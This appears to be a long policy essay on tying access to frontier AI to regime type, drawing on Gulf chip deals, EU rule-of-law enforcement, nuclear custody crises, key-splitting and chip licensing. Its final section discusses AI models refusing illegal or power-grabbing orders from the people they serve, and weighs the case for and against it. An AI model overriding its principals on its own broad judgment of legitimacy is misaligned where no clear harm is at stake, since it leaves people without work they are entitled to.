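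Members promise to cooperate on supply chains. Nearly three dozen countries also signed a declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex. A government could keep both commitments while jailing its critics. Joining does not by itself entitle a country to chips, hosted models or weights. The UAE got its chips through the separate Commerce Department rule.

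### The case for including them

The Gulf states have the money, energy and land that AI companies need. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* describes plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Data centres in the United States face growing public hostility, and *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) reports that uncertainty about American policy could give Gulf technology companies an advantage.

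Supporters also argue that countries refused American chips would turn to China. G42 shows that access to American technology can bring a partner closer to the United States. It removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies around the time Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in it in 2024. But the threat to turn to China is not very strong at present, because Huawei makes only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes the Gulf as having placed a huge bet on Nvidia, so the region depends mainly on the American supplier.

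Close ties may make partners less repressive, but the evidence is mixed. Levitsky and Way found that competitive authoritarian regimes with dense ties to the West usually democratized, but most of those countries were near the EU or the United States, and all of them already held elections that the opposition could win. India is a less encouraging case. It has grown much closer to the United States since the two governments agreed in 2005 to cooperate on civilian nuclear technology, yet its Freedom House score fell 14 points over the same two decades. Closer ties did not prevent this decline, though they may have prevented a worse one.

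### The case against

A repressive government could use better AI against its own people. The UAE has already used American expertise in this way. In 2019 Reuters revealed that former American intelligence employees had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists, journalists and foreign officials. One target was Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights campaigner. An Emirati court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2018 over his social media posts.

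Chips or weights could also leak to China. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's links with Chinese companies. But regime type is an imperfect guide to the risk of leaks. Singapore charged three men in 2025 with deceiving suppliers about the destination of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and American prosecutors have brought smuggling cases in the United States. Chips may be safer in a state with honest customs officers and independent prosecutors than in a freer state without them.

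A host country can also gain power over its supplier. WIRED published a July 2025 memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would probably enrich dictators. He still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, because authoritarian governments could use their place in the supply chain to gain leverage over democracies. The distinction is coherent because an investor with a small stake cannot seize a data centre, but a company that needs more investment still has a reason not to offend its investors.

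### A data centre in Abu Dhabi

The first phase of the UAE–US AI Campus is complete. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the phase's two buildings provide 200 megawatts. Under the plan announced in 2025, G42 builds the first large cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. If each advanced chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 200 megawatts can run roughly 100,000 chips.

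Suppose that the UAE's rulers fell out with Washington and sent soldiers to the campus.

| What is there | What the host could do | What the supplier could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI service | Cut the power or expel the operators | Close accounts and serve other customers from elsewhere |
| Stored weights | Try to copy them from the servers | Withdraw the decryption keys, if it acts in time, and withhold newer models |
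| Chips | Keep them and run other models | Refuse repairs, software updates and replacements |

The service is the easiest thing for the supplier to switch off, as Anthropic did when it shut down two models worldwide in June 2026. The chips are the hardest because, unless they contain technical locks, they would keep running any model with published weights, including Chinese ones.

Refusing to repair seized chips would disable them only slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded about 220 faults in chips or their memory over 54 days, a rate of roughly 9% a year. Not every fault destroys a chip, so most seized chips would probably still work after three years, though newer chips would outperform them by then.

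An open seizure would lose the UAE its future supply of chips, and the United States could freeze Emirati investments there, which the Commerce Department values at more than $1 trillion. Quieter methods are more likely, because a supplier cannot respond to an intrusion it has not noticed. The host could rent computing time to a Chinese company through an intermediary, without moving any chips across a border. It could also recruit an employee, as Saudi agents did at Twitter in 2014 and 2015, when they paid staff to look up the private details of the kingdom's critics.

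The balance would also change as the campus grew. OpenAI could probably replace 200 megawatts elsewhere within months. If it came to depend on several gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, switching them off would hurt OpenAI and its customers as well as the host, so a threat to do so would be less believable.

### What democracies' choices show

Freedom House scores both Saudi Arabia and China 9 out of 100, and V-Dem classes both as closed autocracies. Yet the United States authorises advanced chips for Saudi Arabia and restricts them for China, a difference that alignment with Washington can explain but regime type cannot.

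In its notice on the new UAE rule, the Commerce Department cited trade, investment, decades of cooperation against Iran, and help during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described the rule as a reward. Amodei's proposed coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression, but the publicly known terms of the Gulf deals include no such requirement.

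Regime type still has some influence. Seven of Pax Silica's nine founders are democracies, and the Gulf states had to accept conditions that Japan and Britain did not. But most American allies are democracies, so the influence of regime type is hard to separate from that of alignment with the United States. Where the two conflict, as in the Gulf, alignment has mostly mattered more.

Someone who wants democracies to lead in AI can consistently defend these deals with the UAE. The worry is that an authoritarian rival will have the best systems, and the UAE is a customer that relies on American companies for its chips and models. That defence is reasonable as long as the reliance lasts. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on who can cut off whom, and a supplier has to establish that separately for each data centre.

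## What could AI governance be tied to besides regime type?

If suppliers judged every data centre separately, governments could not tell in advance what would make them lose access to AI. A general rule has to rest on some fact about the holder, and regime type is only one option. That fact should predict whether a government will use AI safely, and outsiders should be able to measure it. It should change slowly, or at least visibly, so that suppliers have time to respond. It should also be hard to fake, because a government that wants chips has an incentive to look better than it is.

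A rule could depend on particular checks instead of regime type, such as a court that can see how agencies use AI on classified networks. It could also depend on a government's observed conduct, or on hardware or software restrictions that inspectors have verified, such as one that lets a data centre run only approved models.

| Basis | Does it predict safe conduct? | Can outsiders measure it? | How does it change? | Is it hard to fake? |
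|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Fairly well for killing and torture at home, poorly for covert action abroad | Yes, once a year and with some dispute | Usually slowly, but the scores lag | Fairly; staging an election is easier than fooling many independent experts |
| Particular checks | Well, if the check covers the use in question | Laws are easy to read, practice is harder to see | Visibly if a government dismisses judges, less so if it stops informing them | Only if someone tests the check |
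| Observed conduct | Fairly well for familiar abuses, poorly for new abilities | Only once it comes to light | Sometimes suddenly, with a new leader or a war | No, because governments can hide it |
| Verified technical limits | Very well for whatever the limits block | Yes, if inspectors get access | Within minutes, if someone disables them | Fairly, if inspections are frequent and independent |

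None of the four passes every test. A government's past conduct is more useful for ruling it out than for clearing it. The UAE's hacking of activists is a good reason for caution, but a clean record may only mean that nobody has found anything yet. Technical limits work regardless of a ruler's intentions, but they block only the uses that someone anticipated. A government whose data centre is restricted to approved models could still use one of them to search millions of people's location records.

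Particular checks look like the best supplement to regime type, because they are the main reason to expect a democracy to behave better. But it is hard to tell an effective check from an ineffective one. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about AI laboratories, want anyone who claims to have control to provide a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested under independent observation.

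Outsiders could likewise ask which judges review classified AI use, when they started, how many uses they have examined and how many changed as a result. A government could publish such figures without revealing secrets. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials classify the content of a record but never its existence. The number of changes probably matters most, because judges can know about a practice and keep approving it, as those on the American surveillance court did for years with the NSA's collection of phone records.

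### How other bodies have enforced democratic conditions

Several international bodies and one American aid agency have tied membership or money to democracy, with very different results.

| Body and country | What triggered action | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO: Portugal, Greece, Turkey | Neither dictatorship nor coups led to expulsion | NATO never expelled them | Little that NATO can take credit for |
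| EU: Poland | The government's takeover of the courts from late 2015 | Two years to a formal case, over six to withheld recovery money | Some concessions, then wider reform after the 2023 election |
| EU: Hungary | Corruption and weakened checks under Orbán, from 2010 | Eight years to a formal case, 12 to suspended funds | Partial reforms, then many more after the 2026 election |
| Council of Europe: Russia | The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 | 20 days | Russians lost the right to take new abuses to the European Court of Human Rights |
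| Millennium Challenge Corporation: Malawi | Police killings of protesters in July 2011 | Days to a hold on aid, eight months to suspension | A new president reversed course, and the aid resumed in June 2012 |

The preamble to NATO's founding treaty mentions democracy, but Portugal signed it in 1949 as a dictatorship. Greece stayed in NATO after its army seized power in 1967, and so did Turkey after its coups of 1960 and 1980. The treaty has no expulsion clause, and during the Cold War the allies valued Portugal's airfields in the Azores enough to accept its lack of free elections. Since 1995 NATO has expected new members to be democracies with civilian control of the armed forces. This gave Eastern European applicants a reason to reform, but a much weaker one once they had joined.

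The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was stricter with the Greek officers, who withdrew Greece in 1969 to avoid suspension. It was slower to act against Russia. Its parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegates' votes after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Russia stopped paying its dues in 2017, and the assembly restored the votes in 2019. The assembly had acted because Russia attacked another country, and Russia had kept its seat while it was becoming an autocracy.

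The EU has used both voting rights and money to try to hold members to its values. Article 7 of its founding treaty allows members to suspend a country's voting rights, but every other government must first agree that the country is seriously and persistently breaching those values. Poland and Hungary promised to protect each other, so neither lost its vote. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened Poland's case in December 2017 and closed it in May 2024, after Tusk had replaced the government whose actions prompted it. Hungary's case began in 2018 and then largely stalled, according to Daily News Hungary.

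Withholding money worked better, partly because of the voting rule. Under a regulation adopted in 2020, 15 of the 27 governments can suspend funds if they represent 65% of the EU's population, so one friendly government cannot block the decision. At the end of 2022 they suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary (Law Society of Ireland, *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters*, 2026). Orbán then passed some judicial reforms. In December 2023 the Commission released a separate €10.2 billion (Portfolio, *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*, 2023), on the eve of a summit where the EU needed Orbán not to veto membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said the reforms justified the payment, but the European Parliament sued it over the decision.

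Progress was much faster under Magyar. He agreed terms with the Commission in May 2026 and reported in September that Hungary had met the conditions for the suspended funds. Member governments lifted the suspension in October, which freed €4.2 billion. The Hungarian government said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). In November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for a further €10 billion, according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

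Euronews (2026) counted 27 conditions, called "super-milestones", for the recovery money, including joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office and strengthening Hungary's anti-corruption authority. A further €2.2 billion depended on academic freedom, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* (2026). Hungary could therefore earn the money back in parts, and each part gave it a reason to make a particular reform.

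Withholding funds had limited effect on a government that did not want to comply and brought quick results from one that did. It may also have helped bring the second government to power, since Magyar campaigned on recovering the money, but how many votes this won him is unknown.

The Millennium Challenge Corporation, which Congress created in 2004, has graded poor countries on public scorecards. For more than a decade, a country could qualify for aid only if it passed at least half of 20 indicators, including the one for corruption. It also had to score either above 17 out of 40 for political rights or above 25 out of 60 for civil liberties, both measured by Freedom House. In a 2006 working paper, Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc found that potential recipients improved about 25% more indicators after the agency was created than before. The study covers only the agency's first years, but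 it suggests that some governments will respond to a published standard when aid depends on meeting it.

### Late scores and pressure on the scorers

V-Dem publishes its scores each March, and they lag behind events, as Hungary's label did after Orbán's defeat. If a government dismantled its courts in January 2027, its score would not reflect this until March 2028, and the government could keep receiving new chips and models for those 14 months.

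A score also becomes less reliable once something valuable depends on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them. In 2021, outside investigators found that staff had altered data under pressure from senior management while the bank was seeking China's support for a capital increase. The changes raised China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition. The bank then abandoned the ranking.

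V-Dem and Freedom House now have little to gain from flattering a government. If their scores decided which countries could buy 100,000 advanced chips, they could expect lobbying, threats to their funding and pressure on the local experts they consult. Freedom House has long relied heavily on American government grants, which would put it in a difficult position if the United States were under review.

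Governments can also satisfy a measure honestly while defeating its purpose. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing very sick patients. Similarly, a government that loses chips whenever it disobeys a court could appoint judges who never rule against it.

### A graduated rule

One way to reduce the delay is to respond to events with a date, such as the dismissal of a judge, and keep the annual scores as a backstop. Suppose a supplier and a government wrote this rule into their contract:

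| Step | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The executive disobeys a final court ruling for 30 days; **or** removes senior judges outside the normal procedure, alone or through its allies in the legislature; **or** denies a legislative committee records of classified AI use for 60 days; **or** V-Dem's score for judicial or legislative limits falls by 0.10 within two years | An independent panel reports within 30 days, and supply continues |
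| Limits on new capability | The panel confirms a serious loss of restraint, and the government has not reversed it after 90 days | The supplier provides no new chips or more capable models, but existing services continue |
| Withdrawal | The loss continues for another 180 days, or the government cancels a national election | The supplier ends its hosted services, updates and repairs |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they can be applied to El Salvador, where the new legislature dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber on 1 May 2021. The panel would have reported by 31 May, limits on new capability would have begun on 29 August, and withdrawal would have followed on 25 February 2022. V-Dem published its first scores covering the dismissals in March 2022. The rule might not have saved the judges, but every step would have taken effect before a rule based on annual scores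 had begun.

The waiting periods give a country time to correct itself. An immediate cut-off would have punished South Korea in December 2024, just after its checks had worked.

The panel is necessary because an automatic penalty would treat an attack on a court the same as a disputed attempt to repair one. In 2016 Poland's Law and Justice government refused to publish Constitutional Tribunal rulings that went against it. In 2024 Donald Tusk's government also stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings, on the grounds that some of its judges had been unlawfully appointed.

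A list of events will also be incomplete. None of the events in the table covers President Trump's dismissal of inspectors general in January 2025. V-Dem's score for legislative limits fell by 0.25 that year, which would have led to a review under the backstop, but only in March 2026.

### Enforcing the rule against the strongest member

Such a review would have had no obvious enforcer, because the United States is the main supplier. The EU could put pressure on Hungary because Hungary received more from the common budget than it paid in. The EU has much less power over its largest members. Germany had insisted that countries using the euro face penalties if their budget deficits stayed above 3% of GDP. When Germany and France broke that limit, finance ministers suspended the penalty procedure against both in November 2003, and the EU loosened the rules in 2005.

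America's partners have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and so does NATO, to which the Netherlands belongs. Cutting off American companies because Congress had become too weak would be an enormous risk for both countries. Amodei's proposed coalition would face the same problem.

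For the United States, the rule would probably work mainly as a public warning. Congress could hold hearings on the panel's findings, and an AI company could cite them when refusing to loosen the terms of a contract. Such a warning is much weaker than withdrawal. Outsiders could enforce the rule against Hungary or the UAE but not against the United States, the democratic government most likely to hold frontier AI.

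### The defence of the simple label

Defenders of regime type can reply that it is an imperfect summary of many checks but still the best one available. Checks support one another, and a government can weaken any one of them while leaving the law that created it in place. Armstrong and Davenport found that no single institution made a meaningful difference to repression by itself, which is a good reason not to rely on one court alone. A summary is also harder to manipulate than a long list of criteria, because officials who want to sell chips to a friendly autocracy will look for the criteria it meets.

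This is a strong argument for using regime type to decide whom to trust at first. It is a weaker argument for using it to decide what to do afterwards, because an average can hide the change that matters. A sensible rule could base initial access on regime type and make continued access depend on particular checks. Regime type would still be useful where a supplier cannot inspect those checks, as in most closed autocracies.

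### A citizens' assembly outside governments and companies

All of these rules leave governments or companies in charge of applying them. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, wants ordinary people to have a say instead. She first proposed this in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), written with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), she and Tang call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

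The essay compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a situation from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 3 to each country, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down too, slowing down is the better choice when:

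3*p* > 2, or *p* > 2/3

Each country therefore needs to be fairly confident about the other. Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators that AI companies hire, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government.

The comparison holds only if both countries prefer a shared slowdown to winning alone. If both preferred winning alone, each would do better by racing whatever the other did, and reassurance would not be enough to slow them down. Amodei's claim that AI brings decisive power suggests that some leaders may have this preference.

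In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a three-stage process. First, AI models would consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a statement of what those people want AI to do and never do. People would then debate the draft online in real time. Finally, local and national assemblies would meet, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, would ratify or replace the text. No court could enforce the result. Landemore expects it to gain authority over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, and says countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies.

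The consultation would lose some of the independence that makes the idea attractive. Landemore thinks only the AI companies' platforms can reach so many people quickly. She acknowledges that their models would not summarise opinions neutrally, and cites an Economist investigation that found models' answers often reflect more extreme values than the average person's. The later stages are meant to correct this bias. In May, the Carnegie Endowment warned that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation well.

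A randomly chosen Chinese citizen who criticised Beijing's use of AI could be punished at home, so the assembly might hear much more about American abuses than Chinese ones. A country would lose its chip supplies only if other governments agreed to withhold them, so enforcement would still depend on the states the assembly is supposed to be independent of.

Smaller assemblies have worked. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. But the county had asked for their advice, and they did not need access to military secrets. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that organisers were setting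 up, at first to discuss climate change.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a narrower role that would fit a graduated rule well. An assembly could set the limits within which officials may act in an emergency, then judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. It could choose the triggers before anyone knew which government would meet them, and rule on disputed cases like Poland's unpublished judgments. A government would find its members harder to win over in advance than a permanent panel of experts, because they would be chosen by lot and serve briefly. But to judge classified uses of AI, they would need access that governments often refuse even to elected legislators.

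## Can custody be arranged to survive a change of regime?

A government may already have the weights of a frontier AI model and the machines to run them by the time a panel or a citizens' assembly decides that it should lose access. Custody arrangements determine who can physically and legally use, copy, change or switch off a system, and they could take effect sooner. For example, a model might stop working unless several countries renewed their approval every month.

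Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) reports that four of the nine states that built them went through a severe political crisis that affected the weapons' security or control.

### Four nuclear cases

| Case | Who had possession? | Who could use the weapons? | What prevented misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warheads in Ukraine, 1991–1996 | Troops on Ukrainian soil, many of whom swore loyalty to Ukraine | Leaders in Moscow | Moscow's control of the launch system, then a deal to remove the warheads |
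| South Africa's bombs, before majority rule in 1994 | The state arms company | The white-minority government | The government dismantled them |
| A French test device in Algeria, April 1961 | The army at a test site in the Sahara | The staff of the test site | The commander refused to give it to rebel generals, and his staff exploded it |
| American bombs at Incirlik air base, Turkey, July 2016 | American troops on a Turkish base | The American president | Guards, vaults and coded locks, though nobody is known to have tried to take the bombs |

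When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, including 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) explains that the launch system was built as a single unit, with underground cables leading directly to Moscow. In April 1992 Ukraine's president claimed "administrative" control, and some troops began to take a Ukrainian oath. By mid-1993 the guards at the main warhead stores had taken it too, but the top missile commanders kept the old Soviet oath until early 1994. In *Looking Back*, Budjeryn describes Ukraine's position as "legal possession without operational control".

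That position might not have lasted. Sokolski and Tertrais note that Ukraine ordered a study of how to bypass the launch codes, and the Belfer Center at Harvard judges that Ukraine could have developed the missing parts of a weapons programme fairly quickly. The locks allowed time for a negotiation. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads in return for compensation and promises, including one from Russia, to respect its borders. Russia broke its promise 20 years later when it seized Crimea.

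Control was also uncertain in Moscow during the attempted coup of August 1991. At some point the plotters had all three of the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, the chiefs of the three strategic services responded by cutting the plotters off from the command system. Once the plotters had the briefcases, the remaining safeguard was the judgement of these three officers.

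The French case also depended on an officer. In April 1961 four generals seized Algiers to stop France from giving up Algeria, while a nuclear device was ready for testing in the Sahara. The rebels wanted General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test site, to hand it over, and he refused. On 25 April, as the revolt was failing, his staff exploded it. Jadaliyya's *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire* summarises Tertrais's argument that the crisis made them explode it sooner than they otherwise would have, despite poor weather and little time to prepare. The blog Cockpit DZ quotes the physicist Yves Rocard as saying the purpose was "to rid the site of any atomic bomb". Tertrais thinks the danger was smaller than many people have believed.

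South Africa had built six nuclear bombs. President F. W. de Klerk closed the programme soon after he took office in 1989, and workers had dismantled the bombs by 1991, three years before the first election open to all races. De Klerk said the country no longer faced the threats that had justified them. Critics suspect that he did not want a Black majority government to inherit them. Whatever his motive, an undemocratic government decided what its democratic successor would hold. A custody arrangement that locks out every new regime would lock out a democratic government that replaces an authoritarian one, just as it would lock out the leaders of a coup.

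Outside estimates put the number of American nuclear bombs at Incirlik air base in Turkey at about 50. During the 2016 coup attempt, Turkish tanker aircraft from the base refuelled the rebels' fighter jets. The government arrested the base's Turkish commander and cut off its outside electricity for nearly a week. Turkey could isolate the base but could not easily have used the bombs, because they need a code before they can explode.

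### Why weights are harder to guard than warheads

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice, whereas guards can detect the theft of a bomb by counting the ones that are left. The possibility of copying also rules out South Africa's solution in many cases, since deleting a model before a change of government achieves little if anybody has another copy.

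A model is useful only while it is running, and a government that relies on one for intelligence or cyberdefence will want it running all day. The model's keys therefore have to be in almost constant use, which gives an intruder many more opportunities than a nuclear weapon would, since a weapon can stay locked for decades and still deter an enemy.

AI is easier to control in another respect, because a stolen copy is of limited use without the chips, electricity and staff to run it on a large scale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that frontier training depends on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But Belfield also reported that in 2024 no AI company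 protected its model weights well enough to stop organised criminals or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

### From promises to keys

The simplest safeguard is a rule that several parties must approve certain uses. The former Soviet republics had such a rule. Under an agreement of December 1991, Russia's president could order a nuclear strike only with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, but they had no means of stopping him. Ukraine wanted a "blocking button", but Budjeryn reports that the director of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems said engineers could not add one without Russia's agreement. The joint command that was supposed to carry out the agreement did not last. Sokolski and Tertrais report that Russia's defence minister abruptly took the commander's briefcase in July 1993.

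Cryptography can make joint approval a technical requirement. A developer would encrypt the stored weights and divide the key among several holders. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key so that any three of five holders can recover it, while any two learn nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 7, though real keys are enormous numbers. Whoever sets up the system picks a random curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as:

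y = 7 + 2x + 3x²

Each holder receives one point on the curve. At x = 1 the value is 12, at x = 2 it is 23, and at x = 3 it is 40. Only one curve of this type passes through any three points, so three holders can work out its value at zero. For these points the calculation is:

3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7

With only two points, every possible key has a curve that fits them, so two holders know no more about the key than an outsider does. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, because ordinary whole numbers would reveal hints.

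The mathematics is sound, but it protects only the encrypted copy. The company that trains a model has the weights in usable form from the start. Once three holders have unlocked the model, the machines that run it also need usable weights, and whoever controls those machines can try to copy the weights. Some chips can keep data encrypted until it reaches the processor, which makes copying harder. Methods that run a model without decrypting it have so far been too slow for models this large.

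Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies key-sharing to a joint project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. The nine suggested founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Forethought proposes these measures mainly to guard against the United States trying to take over the project, and it describes the note as work in progress.

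### How safe are five keyholders?

Suppose five countries hold shares of a key and any three can unlock the model. Each has a 10% chance of falling to a government that would misuse its share, which is what a yearly risk of 0.5% comes to over 20 years. If the countries fail independently, the chance that at least three fail is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or 0.9%

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five countries fail. Dividing the key therefore cuts the risk from 10% with a single holder to less than 1%.

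Democracies tend to fail in waves, however. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a bad period in which each country fails with probability 55%, and a 90% chance of a calm one in which each fails with probability 5%. The average risk for each country is still 10%. But the chance that at least three fail is now:

0.1 × 0.593 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.060, or 6%

This is seven times as high as before, and almost all of it comes from the bad period. If the five countries always failed together, the chance would be 10%, and dividing the key would give no protection.

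Requiring more keys makes misuse less likely but also makes legitimate use harder. Suppose a government needs the model to stop a serious cyberattack, and each key holder has a 10% chance of refusing or being unreachable, independently of the others.

| Keys needed out of five | Enough holders fail, if independent | Enough holders fail, with waves | Legitimate use blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
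| 4 | 0.05% | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 41% |

Adding countries helps less than it seems to, because their failures can coincide. With nine holders and six keys needed, as in Forethought's design, the risk is about 0.006% if failures are independent but 3.6% if they come in the same waves. Choosing holders that are unlikely to fail for the same reason matters more. Nine close allies of the United States would probably be a poor choice, though they are the countries most likely to trust one another with the keys.

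The number of keys required should also depend on the action. Copying the weights cannot be undone, so it might require four keys. Two holders could be enough to pause a model for two weeks, because a mistaken pause does limited harm. If governments turn bad independently of one another, there is an 8.1% chance that two bad governments could abuse the power to pause. That seems tolerable as long as hospitals and power grids do not depend on the model.

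### Chips that need a new licence

Custody can also apply to the machines. Under a scheme called offline licensing, a manufacturer would build each chip to recognise the licensing authority's digital signature. The authority would send a signed licence for a fixed amount of computing, and the chip would stop or slow down once it had used that up. If a government seized a data centre, the authority would only have to stop sending licences. A remote off switch needs a signal to reach the site, which soldiers could prevent by cutting the cable.

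Nuclear weapons are a rough parallel, since warheads and missiles need regular maintenance. In 1992 a Ukrainian missile designer argued that his country could gain leverage from servicing missiles deployed in Russia. Ukraine also needed Russian help with its own warheads. Each country could make the other's weapons decay by withholding maintenance, but this would take years, whereas a chip licence could expire in a month.

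A government that seized a site with one-month licences could still run the model for up to a month, long enough to carry out a coup. Daily licences would shorten that time, but a fault at the licensing authority could then shut down legitimate data centres around the world within a day.

A state with skilled engineers might also tamper with the chips. Belfield suggests inspections to check for this and describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the computation itself. A hostile government would deny inspectors access, though that would be a good reason to withhold the next licence.

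The larger problem is who issues the licences. If the US Commerce Department issued them, they could restrain a data centre in Abu Dhabi but not the American government, which would gain an off switch for everyone else's AI. An authority that needed signatures from several countries would be safer, and the calculation for keyholders would also apply to it.

### Shared ownership and the example of Intelsat

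Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran the first global satellite communications network. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed support from members holding another 12.5%.

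When these decisions concerned budgets, contracts or launches, the extra support needed fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that much, so the European members could delay a decision but not block it permanently. A similar rule could soften the trade-off between misuse and obstruction, with four keys needed at first and three after 60 days. But it would also reward a hostile government that was prepared to wait, so it suits decisions about budgets better than decisions about copying weights.

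Intelsat also shows that a dominant country will sometimes agree to give up power later. The United States accepted that members would renegotiate the first agreement. Under the new agreement, which took effect in 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, and the American company that managed the system began to hand over management to Intelsat itself. By then, the United States had the global network it wanted.

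The comparison between Intelsat and a jointly owned AI model is weakest on seizure. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for secret communications, so Intelsat never held a country's most important military technology. A member's soldiers could have occupied a ground station but not a satellite. A jointly owned AI model would be in data centres, each on the territory of a government whose soldiers could occupy it.

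Forethought's voting rules for AI illustrate the difficulty. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and major decisions, including enforcement of the agreement, would need two-thirds. The other members could therefore never outvote the United States to punish it for breaking the rules, and would have to rely on the keys and off switches for protection.

Joint ownership could also remove an outside check. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that if one government led the race to AGI, other countries might gain access to the weights by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. Such pressure would be less likely to work against a consortium that included the whole chip supply chain. If the consortium's leading member then turned authoritarian, its partners could still withhold supplies, but they would already have delivered many of the chips.

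### Models that refuse

A model could be part of the safeguard. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a 2025 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions serve the people they work for. The idea comes from the law on people who act for others, which gives employees an independent duty to obey the law. That duty stops an employer from profiting by having someone else do the harm.

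A model's duty to follow the law would help most against a crude seizure of power, such as an order to arrest legislators, and much less against an elected leader who removes checks by legal means. El Salvador's legislature voted to replace the constitutional judges, and a law-following model, if asked, might well have drafted the resolution. After a successful coup, the new rulers can also change the law that the model follows.

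Existing laws may also miss harms that only AI makes possible. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a person does them but damaging at an AI system's speed or scale. A police officer may lawfully read a stranger's public posts, for example, but a model could read everyone's. The paper adds that legal concepts such as intent are hard to apply to machines.

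Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses a broader test than legality to identify illegitimate power grabs. The test is whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or concealed. A model that applied this test might have declined to help remove El Salvador's judges. But a company in San Francisco would then have decided how its product should treat the vote of an elected and very popular legislature.

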